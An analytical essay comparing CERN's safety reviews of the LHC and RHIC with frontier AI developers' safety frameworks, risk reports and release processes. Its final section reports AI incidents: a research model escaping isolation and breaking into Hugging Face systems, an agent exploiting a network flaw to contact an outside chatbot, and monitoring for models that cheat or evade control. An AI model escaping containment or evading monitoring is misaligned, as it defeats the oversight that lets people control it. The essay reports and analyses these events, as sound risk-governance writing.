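According to Johnson, Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days, shortly before the first beam. In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), they calculated from Hawking's formula that a black hole of the size Plaga described would emit only about a tenth of a microwatt. Plaga's figure was 10<sup>23</sup> times higher, although his scenario was supposed to make the radiation weaker. They argued that he had applied the four-dimensional relation between a black hole's mass and its radius where it does not hold. They also said that their white-dwarf limits would apply even in his scenario, and that such a large departure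 from Hawking's result was implausible for black holes of this size. They gave each of these last two points about a sentence and put off a fuller explanation.

Plaga answered in a revised version of his paper that he had used Casadio and Harms's formula instead of the usual one, and that Giddings and Mangano had assumed Casadio and Harms's model was wrong. The two sides were making different comparisons. Plaga's black hole radiates much less than a four-dimensional black hole of the same mass, but vastly more than Hawking's formula allows for one of the same size. Giddings and Mangano probably had the stronger argument, since a model that raises the power by 23 orders of magnitude needs a strong justification. Still, they showed that the scenario conflicts with standard theory, and Plaga was asking what would happen if standard theory failed.

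Plaga's other objection was to the minimum mass that Giddings and Mangano had assumed for black holes. They had set it at three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because physicists cannot reliably predict how black holes behave below that level. Plaga agreed that this was sensible for ordinary research, but he thought a safety argument should also consider lighter black holes. The LHC might make them, and if they interacted with matter more weakly than expected, they might pass through a white dwarf without stopping. Johnson wrote in 2009 that CERN had still not responded to this point.

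Plaga seems to have found a real but narrow gap in the safety argument. With six dimensions, a white dwarf of the Sun's mass has only about twice the stopping power needed for the heaviest black holes, and one of 1.2 solar masses has about six times. An error of less than a factor of ten could therefore matter. But for the Earth to be in danger, the black holes would have to be stable and neutral, interact too weakly to stop in a white dwarf, and yet grow quickly in the Earth's much less dense matter. Plaga did not offer a theory in which all of this happens.

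Plaga also suggested that CERN raise the collision energy in small steps, examine more of the collisions than it planned to record, and stop the machine at once if a detector picked up signs of a long-lived black hole. Johnson reports that the breakdown of September 2008 led CERN to plan its first physics run at half the design energy. This was closer to the gradual start Plaga wanted, but CERN did it for engineering reasons.

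### Two further analyses

In *Exclusion of black hole disaster scenarios at the LHC*, Koch, Bleicher and Stöcker (2008) listed the ways a black hole could develop and argued that all of them were harmless. It could radiate strongly, weakly or hardly at all, and it could keep its charge or lose it. They argued, for instance, that a weakly radiating black hole could not shed its charge quickly enough, so the Earth or the Sun would have stopped those made by cosmic rays. They also emphasised that a neutral black hole that absorbs matter without losing momentum must slow down as it gets heavier, and found that white dwarfs would trap it.

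They described their argument as independent, but they took part of it from Giddings and Mangano and thanked Mangano for his comments. They also acknowledged a discussion with Plaga, who complained that they had cited his paper under the wrong scenario. Their work is useful as a second check of the logic, but it is weaker confirmation of the numbers than a calculation made from scratch would be.

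Casadio and Harms examined the safety question with Sergio Fabi in 2009 and argued against catastrophic growth. Their conclusion carried some weight because Plaga had built his scenario on Casadio and Harms's model. According to Plaga, their calculations broadly agreed with his, and the disagreement was over one number, the mass at which a black hole's radiation returns to its normal strength. If that mass is below about 13,000 kilograms, the black hole evaporates before it can grow out of control. The three physicists considered values above 10,000 kilograms unreasonable. Plaga replied that one of their own formulas gave 110,000 kilograms if the extra dimension was 44 micrometres, the largest size experiments then allowed.

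The physicists who knew the model best took Plaga's scenario seriously enough to calculate its consequences, which supports his view that Giddings and Mangano should have considered it. But the physicists who did the calculation also thought the dangerous values were unrealistic.

### What running the LHC has shown

Physicists have since used LHC data to test parts of the argument. ATLAS and CMS have searched for the burst of particles that an evaporating black hole would produce, but haven't found one. This makes it less likely that the LHC can create black holes at all. The result doesn't exclude stable, neutral black holes, because they would leave the detector without producing a burst. The evidence on strangelets is more direct, because the heavy-ion data supported the key parts of the argument from heat, as CERN reported in its 2011 addendum.

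The Earth's survival is much weaker evidence. In a talk at CERN in August 2008, John Ellis said the best way to end the argument was to get the LHC working, and that within weeks everyone would know the LSAG had been right. Johnson pointed out that this does not follow, since a black hole could grow unnoticed inside the Earth for a very long time.

Years of safe running count against the fastest scenarios. Plaga's example would have released an enormous amount of energy almost immediately. Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, had calculated that the Earth might last only a little over five years after the first full-energy collisions. CERN arranged for Hermann Nicolai, of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, to comment on Rössler's argument, and Johnson reports that Nicolai found it invalid and inconsistent. The LHC has now run near its design energy for long enough that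 Rössler's prediction should have come true if he had been right.

The LHC's first collisions took place in 2009, about 17 years ago, which is too recent to test the slower scenarios. In the five-dimensional case that Giddings and Mangano considered, a black hole would need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth, so we would expect 17 uneventful years whether or not such a black hole existed. White dwarfs are better evidence because they have been exposed to cosmic rays for up to billions of years.

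## How independent were CERN's reviewers, and how much did it matter?

Nearly everyone who reviewed the LHC's safety was a particle physicist, and most had some tie to CERN. This was hard to avoid, because anyone who understood microscopic black holes well enough to judge the argument probably already worked with CERN or had friends who did. According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN often said that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, and by 2008 the LHC took up almost all of its programme.

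### Who the reviewers were

Four of the five members of the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG), John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann, worked in CERN's theory division. Sources conflict on whether the fifth, Igor Tkachev, also worked at CERN. The first version of the group's report, from June 2008, listed him with a CERN affiliation, and Johnson counts him as a CERN physicist. The revised version of 18 September dropped the affiliation, although a paper he co-wrote that year still listed him in the theory division.

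Mangano was helping to judge his own work when the group relied on the Giddings–Mangano paper. Giddings had no post at CERN while writing it, but in 2006 CERN had approved him for a visiting position, which he held in 2009. Johnson therefore concludes that everyone who wrote the paper or the group's report had a tie to CERN.

The panel from the Scientific Policy Committee (SPC) was less closely tied to the management, but two of its five members worked on LHC experiments. Peter Braun-Munzinger was a senior member of ALICE, the experiment built for heavy-ion collisions, and Matteo Cavalli-Sforza belonged to ATLAS. The other three were theorists. Braun-Munzinger had also helped to develop the thermal model of heavy-ion collisions that the LSAG used in its argument against strangelets, and the report cites his work on it. He was therefore reviewing an argument that used his own model to show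 that his own experiment was safe, but he was also one of the people most likely to notice if the LSAG had misused the model.

The panel had only two to seven weeks to review the two documents before the SPC met in mid-June 2008. In a talk that Johnson cites, Ellis told colleagues that the SPC had received them in May. Ellis also said the SPC had told both sets of authors they had done a "fantastic job".

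### Johnson's comparison with a drug company

Johnson thinks it would be a huge scandal if a pharmaceutical company put a drug on the market because five of its employees had judged it safe, relying on a study by one employee and a scientist due to take up a visiting post there. He sees no reason to hold particle physicists to a lower standard.

The comparison with a drug company is fair about who judged the evidence, but less so about where the evidence came from. A drug company runs its own trials and keeps the records, and an outsider who doubts the results would need patients, money and years of work to repeat them. Giddings and Mangano used data from astronomers who had measured cosmic rays and white dwarfs for other reasons. Johnson counts this as a weakness, since the astronomers might have taken more care had they known that someone would base a safety case on their work. He also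 points out that five of the eight white dwarfs depend on a single 2007 paper. Both are reasonable worries about mistakes, but the astronomers had no reason to favour the LHC, so their data were less open to bias than a company's own trial would be.

The reviewers, by contrast, had a lot to lose. In October 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas after spending $2 billion on it, and many particle physicists lost their jobs. Mangano told a conference at Oxford in 2008 that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity" to close the laboratory.

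Johnson thinks a physicist with private doubts would also have had good reason to keep quiet, because colleagues might reject his papers, refuse him tenure or stop talking to him. If he warned of a disaster and none came, he would be ridiculed. If his warning stopped the machine, other physicists would blame him for ruining the best opportunity in a generation, and he could never prove he had been right. He would come out well only if he supported the LHC and it ran safely.

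The evidence that anyone kept quiet is much weaker. Calogero thanked several colleagues for their help with his critical article on RHIC but did not name them, so as not to associate them with its views. In his August 2008 talk at CERN, Ellis called the LHC's critics "nuts". He also asked whether anyone in the audience thought microscopic black holes would be stable, then joked that he was holding a laser. A community that punishes doubt may behave this way, but one that had no doubts might make the same jokes. In *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, Kapusta (2008) wrote that he knew of no professional physicist who was truly worried. If Johnson is right about the incentives, physicists would have sounded almost unanimous even if a few were worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

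Johnson gives further examples to support his complaint that the claims grew stronger as they were passed up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano had called their astronomical data "solid", but the SPC called the data "irrefutable" and the LSAG's work "proof".

But the wording did not become stronger quite as he describes. The 2003 Study Group had already written that black holes posed no "conceivable risk", so when the LSAG reported "no conceivable danger" in 2008, it was repeating an earlier claim with a better argument to support it. The word "proof" is harder to defend, because the white-dwarf argument depends on assumptions about the black holes the LHC might make, and Plaga soon challenged one of those assumptions.

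Physicists may have chosen such absolute language because careful language had gone badly before. In 1999 the Sunday Times quoted John Nelson, a physicist at the University of Birmingham, as saying that any risk from RHIC was astonishingly unlikely but that he could not prove there was none. Kapusta thought a worried reader would find little comfort in this. (When he repeated the quotation in an after-dinner talk on a Danube cruise, a voice from the far end of the boat called out that it was John Nelson and that the newspaper had misquoted him.)

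### The RHIC committee's "comfortable" margin

The RHIC review of 1999 had drawn similar complaints. Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and legal scholar, objected in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* that the committee's four members had strong reasons to want the experiments to go ahead. Johnson repeats the charge and says three of the four were experimental physicists who planned to work at RHIC and later did. Kapusta identifies only two experimentalists, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss, and notes that Posner had counted the theorist Frank Wilczek as a third.

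Kapusta replied that Busza and Sandweiss had, to his knowledge, never worked in the same collaboration, and that the two theorists had never written a paper together before the report. He added that physicists enjoy attacking each other's calculations, so another physicist would expect the report to be fair. His reply is a good answer to the suspicion that the four were protecting one another, but it doesn't address Posner's worry that all of them wanted RHIC to run. Kapusta also disclosed an interest of his own, since he had recently joined CMS, one of the LHC experiments.

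The committee's report contains firmer evidence of poor judgment. From the survival of the Moon, the four physicists had worked out upper limits on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth during its planned ten years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, set out the limits under three sets of assumptions about strangelets and multiplied the probabilities by a world population of six billion. The table extends his calculation to all three:

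| Assumptions about strangelets | Limit in the first version | Limit in the revised version | Expected deaths at the revised limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least cautious | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Intermediate | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Most cautious | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

In the first version, the committee wrote that even the two higher limits left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent replied that no sane person would try to reassure the public by saying that a 1 in 10,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth was comfortable.

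*The Black Hole Case* gives the most cautious limits as 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000, which Johnson took from an earlier version of Kent's paper. Johnson later queried them, and in 2015 Kent added a note explaining that he had doubled the probabilities by mistake. The correct limits are about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and Johnson uses the first in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*.

These are all upper limits, and the true risk may be zero. The committee also thought theory alone ruled out a disaster. But Kent argued that anyone who finds a limit reassuring by itself should be willing to run a risk that large, since nothing in the calculation shows that the risk is smaller.

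Kent suggested that four able physicists might have gone wrong by missing that the Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster at RHIC but very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk. If a disaster were almost certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be about e<sup>−10,000</sup>, which is effectively zero. If the chance of a disaster were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one dangerous strangelet there, and the Moon would have had a chance of e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%, of surviving.

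Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, theorists then at CERN who had argued from exploding stars, made a similar mistake. They put the chance of a quick disaster over RHIC's ten years below 1 in 50 million, and concluded that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million periods of ten years, so their limit allowed a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth in that time.

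After Kent's criticism, the RHIC committee tightened its limits by a factor of ten, removed the reassuring phrases and thanked him. The revised report says it does not try to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

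Kent found the mistake by reading a paper that anyone could download. He was not wholly independent either, since he acknowledged financial support from CERN in his own paper. CERN therefore helped pay for some of the sharpest criticism of how physicists, including its own, had judged risk. This is slight evidence that ties to a laboratory don't always silence people.

### Limits agreed in advance, and opposing teams

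Kent wanted society to agree on how much risk was acceptable before anyone built the machine. Well before start-up, researchers would then find out whether the experiment could meet that limit, and experts with no stake in the result would join the debate. He thought it wrong to leave the decision to the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory chose to consult.

To show what such a limit might be, he started from British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted to keep the yearly risk below one in a million for certain accidents that might typically kill about five people. Killing everyone on Earth would be roughly a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require a yearly risk well below 10<sup>−15</sup>. If future generations count as much as the living, and humanity could last another billion years, the figure falls to 10<sup>−22</sup>.

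De Rújula told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability of a disaster by the world's population. Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk would be acceptable if it was smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, perhaps one in a billion a year. Kent objected that one danger does not excuse adding another, just as an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that everyone dies eventually. He accepted that the benefits of research might justify some risk, but said the laboratories should then argue that openly and stop calling the risk negligible.

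Posner tried to weigh RHIC's costs against its benefits. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, and calculated a net loss of about $100 million. Johnson lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, raised RHIC's yearly benefit from $250 million to $350 million, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. Both men were guessing at their inputs, which suggests that a calculation made after the machine is built could support almost any decision.

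Kent's very low limits on acceptable risk would be hard to meet, and the bounds drawn from the Moon's survival were far too weak to meet them. He doubted that people would ever agree on an exact number. But even a loose limit set beforehand would have made it difficult for the RHIC committee to calculate a risk of 1 in 10,000 and then call it comfortable. An odd precedent for such a limit comes from Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, believed Compton had made the number up.

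Calogero's proposal of opposing teams addressed the reviewers' motives. A physicist on the red team would have had the job of proving the experiment dangerous, and so could have raised doubts without seeming disloyal. That would have removed much of the career risk that Johnson describes. Kapusta compared the idea to a court, where each side argues as hard as it can, and thought it made good sense from a lawyer's point of view.

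Some of this happened without formal teams. Dar and his colleagues were defending RHIC, yet they too pointed out that strangelets might break up on the Moon, which weakened the official committee's argument. Kent and Plaga attacked the safety arguments on their own initiative. But volunteers have no right to an answer, and Giddings and Mangano left one of Plaga's two main objections unanswered. No one at CERN had the job of making them reply.

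Posner proposed a federal board that would review research in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* reports that US agencies still largely decide for themselves whether their experiments are safe enough. When they regulate private companies, they are often stricter and may act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

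### Why no court examined the physics

Opponents of the LHC sued in several countries, but no court ruled on whether black holes were dangerous. *The Black Hole Case* describes four attempts:

- **Switzerland:** A court dismissed a claim brought in 2008 because CERN's treaty with the country gives it immunity from legal process.
- **European Court of Human Rights:** Opponents asked for an interim order to halt the start-up. The court refused in a short email that gave no reasons.
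- **Germany:** The plaintiffs wanted the German government to use its membership of CERN to prevent running at full power. They lost and appealed to the Federal Constitutional Court, which declined to take up the complaint in 2010.
- **United States:** Walter Wagner, who had written to Scientific American about RHIC, and Luis Sancho sued the Department of Energy in Hawaii without a lawyer. In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* they argued that the government had helped to pay for the LHC and so had to prepare an environmental impact statement.

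Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the Hawaii case in 2008. She held that American funding and participation were not enough to give the court jurisdiction under the environmental law, and suggested that the dispute belonged in politics. She also wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. Even if the plaintiffs had won, the ruling might only have paused American involvement while officials wrote the environmental impact statement.

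CERN's treaties require it to offer a way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration. Johnson found no sign that any opponent had asked for this. He doubted it would help them, because CERN would control the form of the arbitration.

Even a judge with jurisdiction would have struggled with the physics. In an American court, a hearing on a temporary order can take place ten days after the defendant receives notice, and Ellis thought that even well-educated physicists from other fields might not follow the Giddings–Mangano paper. The usual tests for expert evidence do not help much. One is whether a theory can be tested, but the only decisive test of the critics' theory would destroy the Earth if they were right. Another is whether scientists generally accept the theory, but most of the relevant scientists wanted the machine to run.

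Johnson therefore suggests that judges should look at the people as well as the physics. A court could ask how new the theory was, how often earlier assurances had failed, and whether the reviewers had conflicts of interest. It could also order CERN to produce internal documents and question physicists under oath. He cites a 1946 case in which a US appeals court stopped a coal company from work that might have caused a landslide onto a railway. The court refused to "gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would stop many ordinary activities, so it is a weak basis for deciding about the LHC. The power to demand documents is more useful, since outside reviewers can't find a doubt in a published report if the authors left it out. None of the cases got far enough for a court to use that power.

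### The 2003 and 2008 reports compared

Two groups, one more independent than the other, wrote CERN's two safety reports, so comparing the reports gives a rough test of how much independence mattered. The more independent group produced the weaker argument about black holes.

Nearly all the members of the 2003 Study Group came from outside CERN. They had to reconsider black holes, which the RHIC committee had dismissed in 1999 on the assumption that spacetime has four dimensions. That committee had called a dangerous accelerator "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. In 2001, theorists including Giddings calculated that the LHC might make a black hole every second if there were extra dimensions. The 2003 group accepted that the LHC would produce black holes if the new theory was right, but argued that they would vanish almost at once through Hawking radiation.

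Nobody had observed Hawking radiation. The mathematician Adam Helfer argued in 2003 that the prediction rested on "dubious assumptions". In 2004 William Unruh, who had done much to establish the theory, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that it was still an open question whether real black holes radiate. Unruh later told the New York Times that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate, and that the LHC's critics had missed his point. Still, the 2003 group had based its conclusion on an effect that a leading expert described as unsettled in 2004.

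The LSAG was much closer to CERN, but readers had to take less of its argument on trust because it could draw on Giddings and Mangano, who assumed that black holes don't evaporate through Hawking radiation and then based their argument on white dwarfs. Johnson sees this as the latest in a series of retreats, in which physicists offered an argument with complete confidence and dropped it when somebody found a flaw. That is accurate for the 1999 argument but too harsh on the later change, since Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate and added a second argument in case they didn't. Still, the history justifies some caution about the 2003 report's claim that there was no conceivable risk, which rested on only one main reason.

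The 2003 group's independence probably did not help with this problem because its outside members, like almost all physicists, believed in Hawking radiation. A reviewer can be independent of a laboratory and still share its staff's untested assumptions. Between the two reports, Unruh and Schützhold published their doubts, Wagner used them against CERN, and journalists and the public began asking questions. Outsiders supplied most of the pressure, and Mangano, an insider, did part of the work.

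An older review gives some idea of what happens when the evidence isn't open. In January 1978 a committee met for a day and a half to consider whether the Bevalac accelerator in Berkeley could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Kapusta reproduces its one-page report, dated May 1979. The seven members included physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Columbia and Stony Brook, so the committee was much less dependent on its laboratory than the LSAG was. They agreed unanimously that there was no danger. But few physicists saw the report, and when Kapusta asked the laboratory for a copy, the director's office could not find one. If the committee had made a mistake like the one in the RHIC report, an outsider in Kent's position would have had no report to check.

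These cases suggest, but don't prove, that published evidence did more than independent reviewers to improve the physics. The LSAG had five more years of research than the 2003 group, much more public attention and a long technical paper written for the purpose, and any of these might explain why its argument was better. The 2003 group had also been asked mainly about heavy-ion collisions, whereas the fear of black holes concerned proton-proton collisions.

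Neither group had to deliver bad news, which is when independence would matter most. Nobody knows whether four CERN employees and Tkachev would have reported a danger they could not rule out, three months before the start of a machine costing billions. Hiding a danger at the LHC would have been difficult, because another physicist could have found it from the same public measurements. But that safeguard depends on someone having the training and a reason to spend months on the problem. Johnson thought there were very few such people, and most worked in the field whose experiment they would have been questioning.

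## How does an AI developer decide that its own model is safe enough?

AI developers describe in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they intend to do if a model acquires them, whereas neither CERN's management nor its Council published a test that the LHC had to pass. But each AI company also judges whether its own models have those abilities, and its executives decide how to respond.

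### Thresholds and tests

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic sets four thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons and one each for misalignment and automated research. For each, it gives its own plan and a recommendation for the whole industry, and the recommendation can be much stricter than the plan.

The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for automated research. Once models can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that catastrophe would not become significantly more likely, even if a team backed by a leading state used the model or stole its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer would probably also need controls that its chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic's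 own plan includes ambitious security research, a central log of all critical development work for AI systems to search for signs of trouble, and a published risk report that at least one disinterested outsider has reviewed. The company says it cannot on its own guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Crossing the threshold therefore requires more work from Anthropic but does not automatically stop training or release.

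Anthropic also does not fix its tests in advance. In October 2024 it replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve them beforehand. This is reasonable in such a fast-moving field, but it makes a threshold weaker than the limit Adrian Kent wanted for colliders, because Anthropic chooses what evidence will count after it has described the danger.

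OpenAI works from two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two main levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI does not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For example, a model reaches the middle tier for weapons if it helps novices create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. A model reaches the top tier for loss of control if people can no longer reliably tell, by monitoring the model and its written reasoning, whether it is evading human control. OpenAI describes most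 of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

OpenAI does set some scores in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a new tier, but after a high score the company looks at further evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and then makes what it calls a holistic judgment. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. By then the company was revising its rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

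Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case before external launch, which the company reviews itself. That version also extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

### How Anthropic writes and approves a risk report

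Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report, using tests run by staff and, where the company thinks it appropriate, by outsiders. Colleagues then check the draft for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outside experts for comments. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do with the models.

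They approve the report before sending it to the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The order resembles CERN's in June 2008, when the Council "took note" of a conclusion that others had already reached. However, the Board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high and defends going ahead largely on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk.

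Anthropic can start using a model internally before its next scheduled risk report. If it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days from then to publish an analysis, so the public part of the assessment can come after the risk has begun. In its next full report, the company must also explain how it decided to start using the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

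Anthropic can redact a report for legal reasons, or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. Since a revision in July 2026, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. The revision also reduced the number of staff who must receive the full text. Previously everyone with regular clearance was entitled to it, but now Anthropic must share it with at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions.

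Those employees are an important check because they know things that outsiders don't. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

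Anthropic disclosed many of its own mistakes in its August 2026 risk report, although a company that assesses itself might be expected to hide them. Mowshowitz lists several, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

The most telling case involves the filters meant to stop models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic released the first models with these filters in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report during those eleven months, and later changed that report's verdict on known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*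 (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but its own review had missed the gap in February, and no reader of that report could have found it. Kent, by contrast, found the RHIC committee's mistake by reading its published paper.

### How a model moves from research to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The fullest news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), sets out the protections that the company mainly relies on in each:

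| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and experiments on isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, outside the isolated systems | The model's alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and other organisations | The model's alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

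A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model can move to the next stage. OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence is insufficient.

Once staff start using a model, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI itself describes as a major change in risk. The company therefore tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and publishes the results in a system card. Outsiders also test its most capable models.

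Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject this advice. The company also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail. It "may" consult outside experts but has not promised to do so for every model.

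OpenAI tightened these rules after accidents. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, a research model escaped its isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In September, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A new central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

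The September case is fairly good evidence that the monitoring worked, but poor evidence that the isolation did, which OpenAI had already strengthened after July. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at the research stage.

OpenAI has also begun to describe its assessments as steps towards safety cases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. In *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, it describes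 three sources of evidence and acknowledges that each has limits. They are fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that look for bad behaviour.

### A judgment about the speed of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. In early February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would have liked. The company rewrote the threshold later that month, clarified it in April and changed it again in July.

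One way to cross the present threshold is through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic would have to conclude that:

1. It observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at double the normal rate. The normal rate is what it would see if AI contributed little to the research, and progress must also be twice as fast as the quickest earlier period that lasted at least three model generations.
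2. Automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the effect of a 9-fold (3 × 3) increase in scale. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase. This is much harder to achieve than doubling each researcher's output, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

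The July revision dealt with a case where AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace of progress stays the same because other sources of improvement are slowing down. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the trend might continue without speeding up. The threshold is meant to catch the start of AI systems rapidly improving themselves, so a company could rely very heavily on AI for its research and still be below it.

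The August report, which covered the period up to 15 July, applied the revised definition. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its production software. AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not think AI had yet doubled its speed. According to the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*, capabilities were growing faster than before, though less than twice as fast. Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold and rated the risk from automated research "low". But it was less sure than before, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. METR (2026) had already found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk.

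On 10 November, less than three months after the August report, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The definition includes expected acceleration, so Anthropic did not have to wait for the doubling to happen. This is sensible for a warning threshold, because a developer that waited for proof might have little time left to prepare.

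The judgment would be hard for an outsider to check. Anyone can multiply the rate of cosmic rays by the age of the Earth, but measuring the pace of Anthropic's research requires access to unreleased models and internal records. The nine-fold figure in the policy is only an illustration and does not establish Anthropic's normal rate. Crossing the threshold brings extra duties, which is a reason to believe Anthropic when it reports having done so, but it made the announcement in a document for investors, some of whom would be pleased to hear that progress was about to speed up.

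The threshold's practical consequences are also somewhat unclear. Under the policy, a model that crosses it is "highly capable", and Anthropic must get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers such a model. But the acceleration test describes the pace of a whole field of research rather than the status of a particular model. If Anthropic expects future models to produce the acceleration, a reader cannot easily tell whether any of its current models count as highly capable.

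### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, it could deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or if the required protections were in place. If it could not put those protections in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. In the rewrite of 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to meet such a standard regardless of what other companies did.

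Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic accepted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. CERN could not have made this argument for the LHC, because postponing it would not have led another laboratory to start a more dangerous machine.

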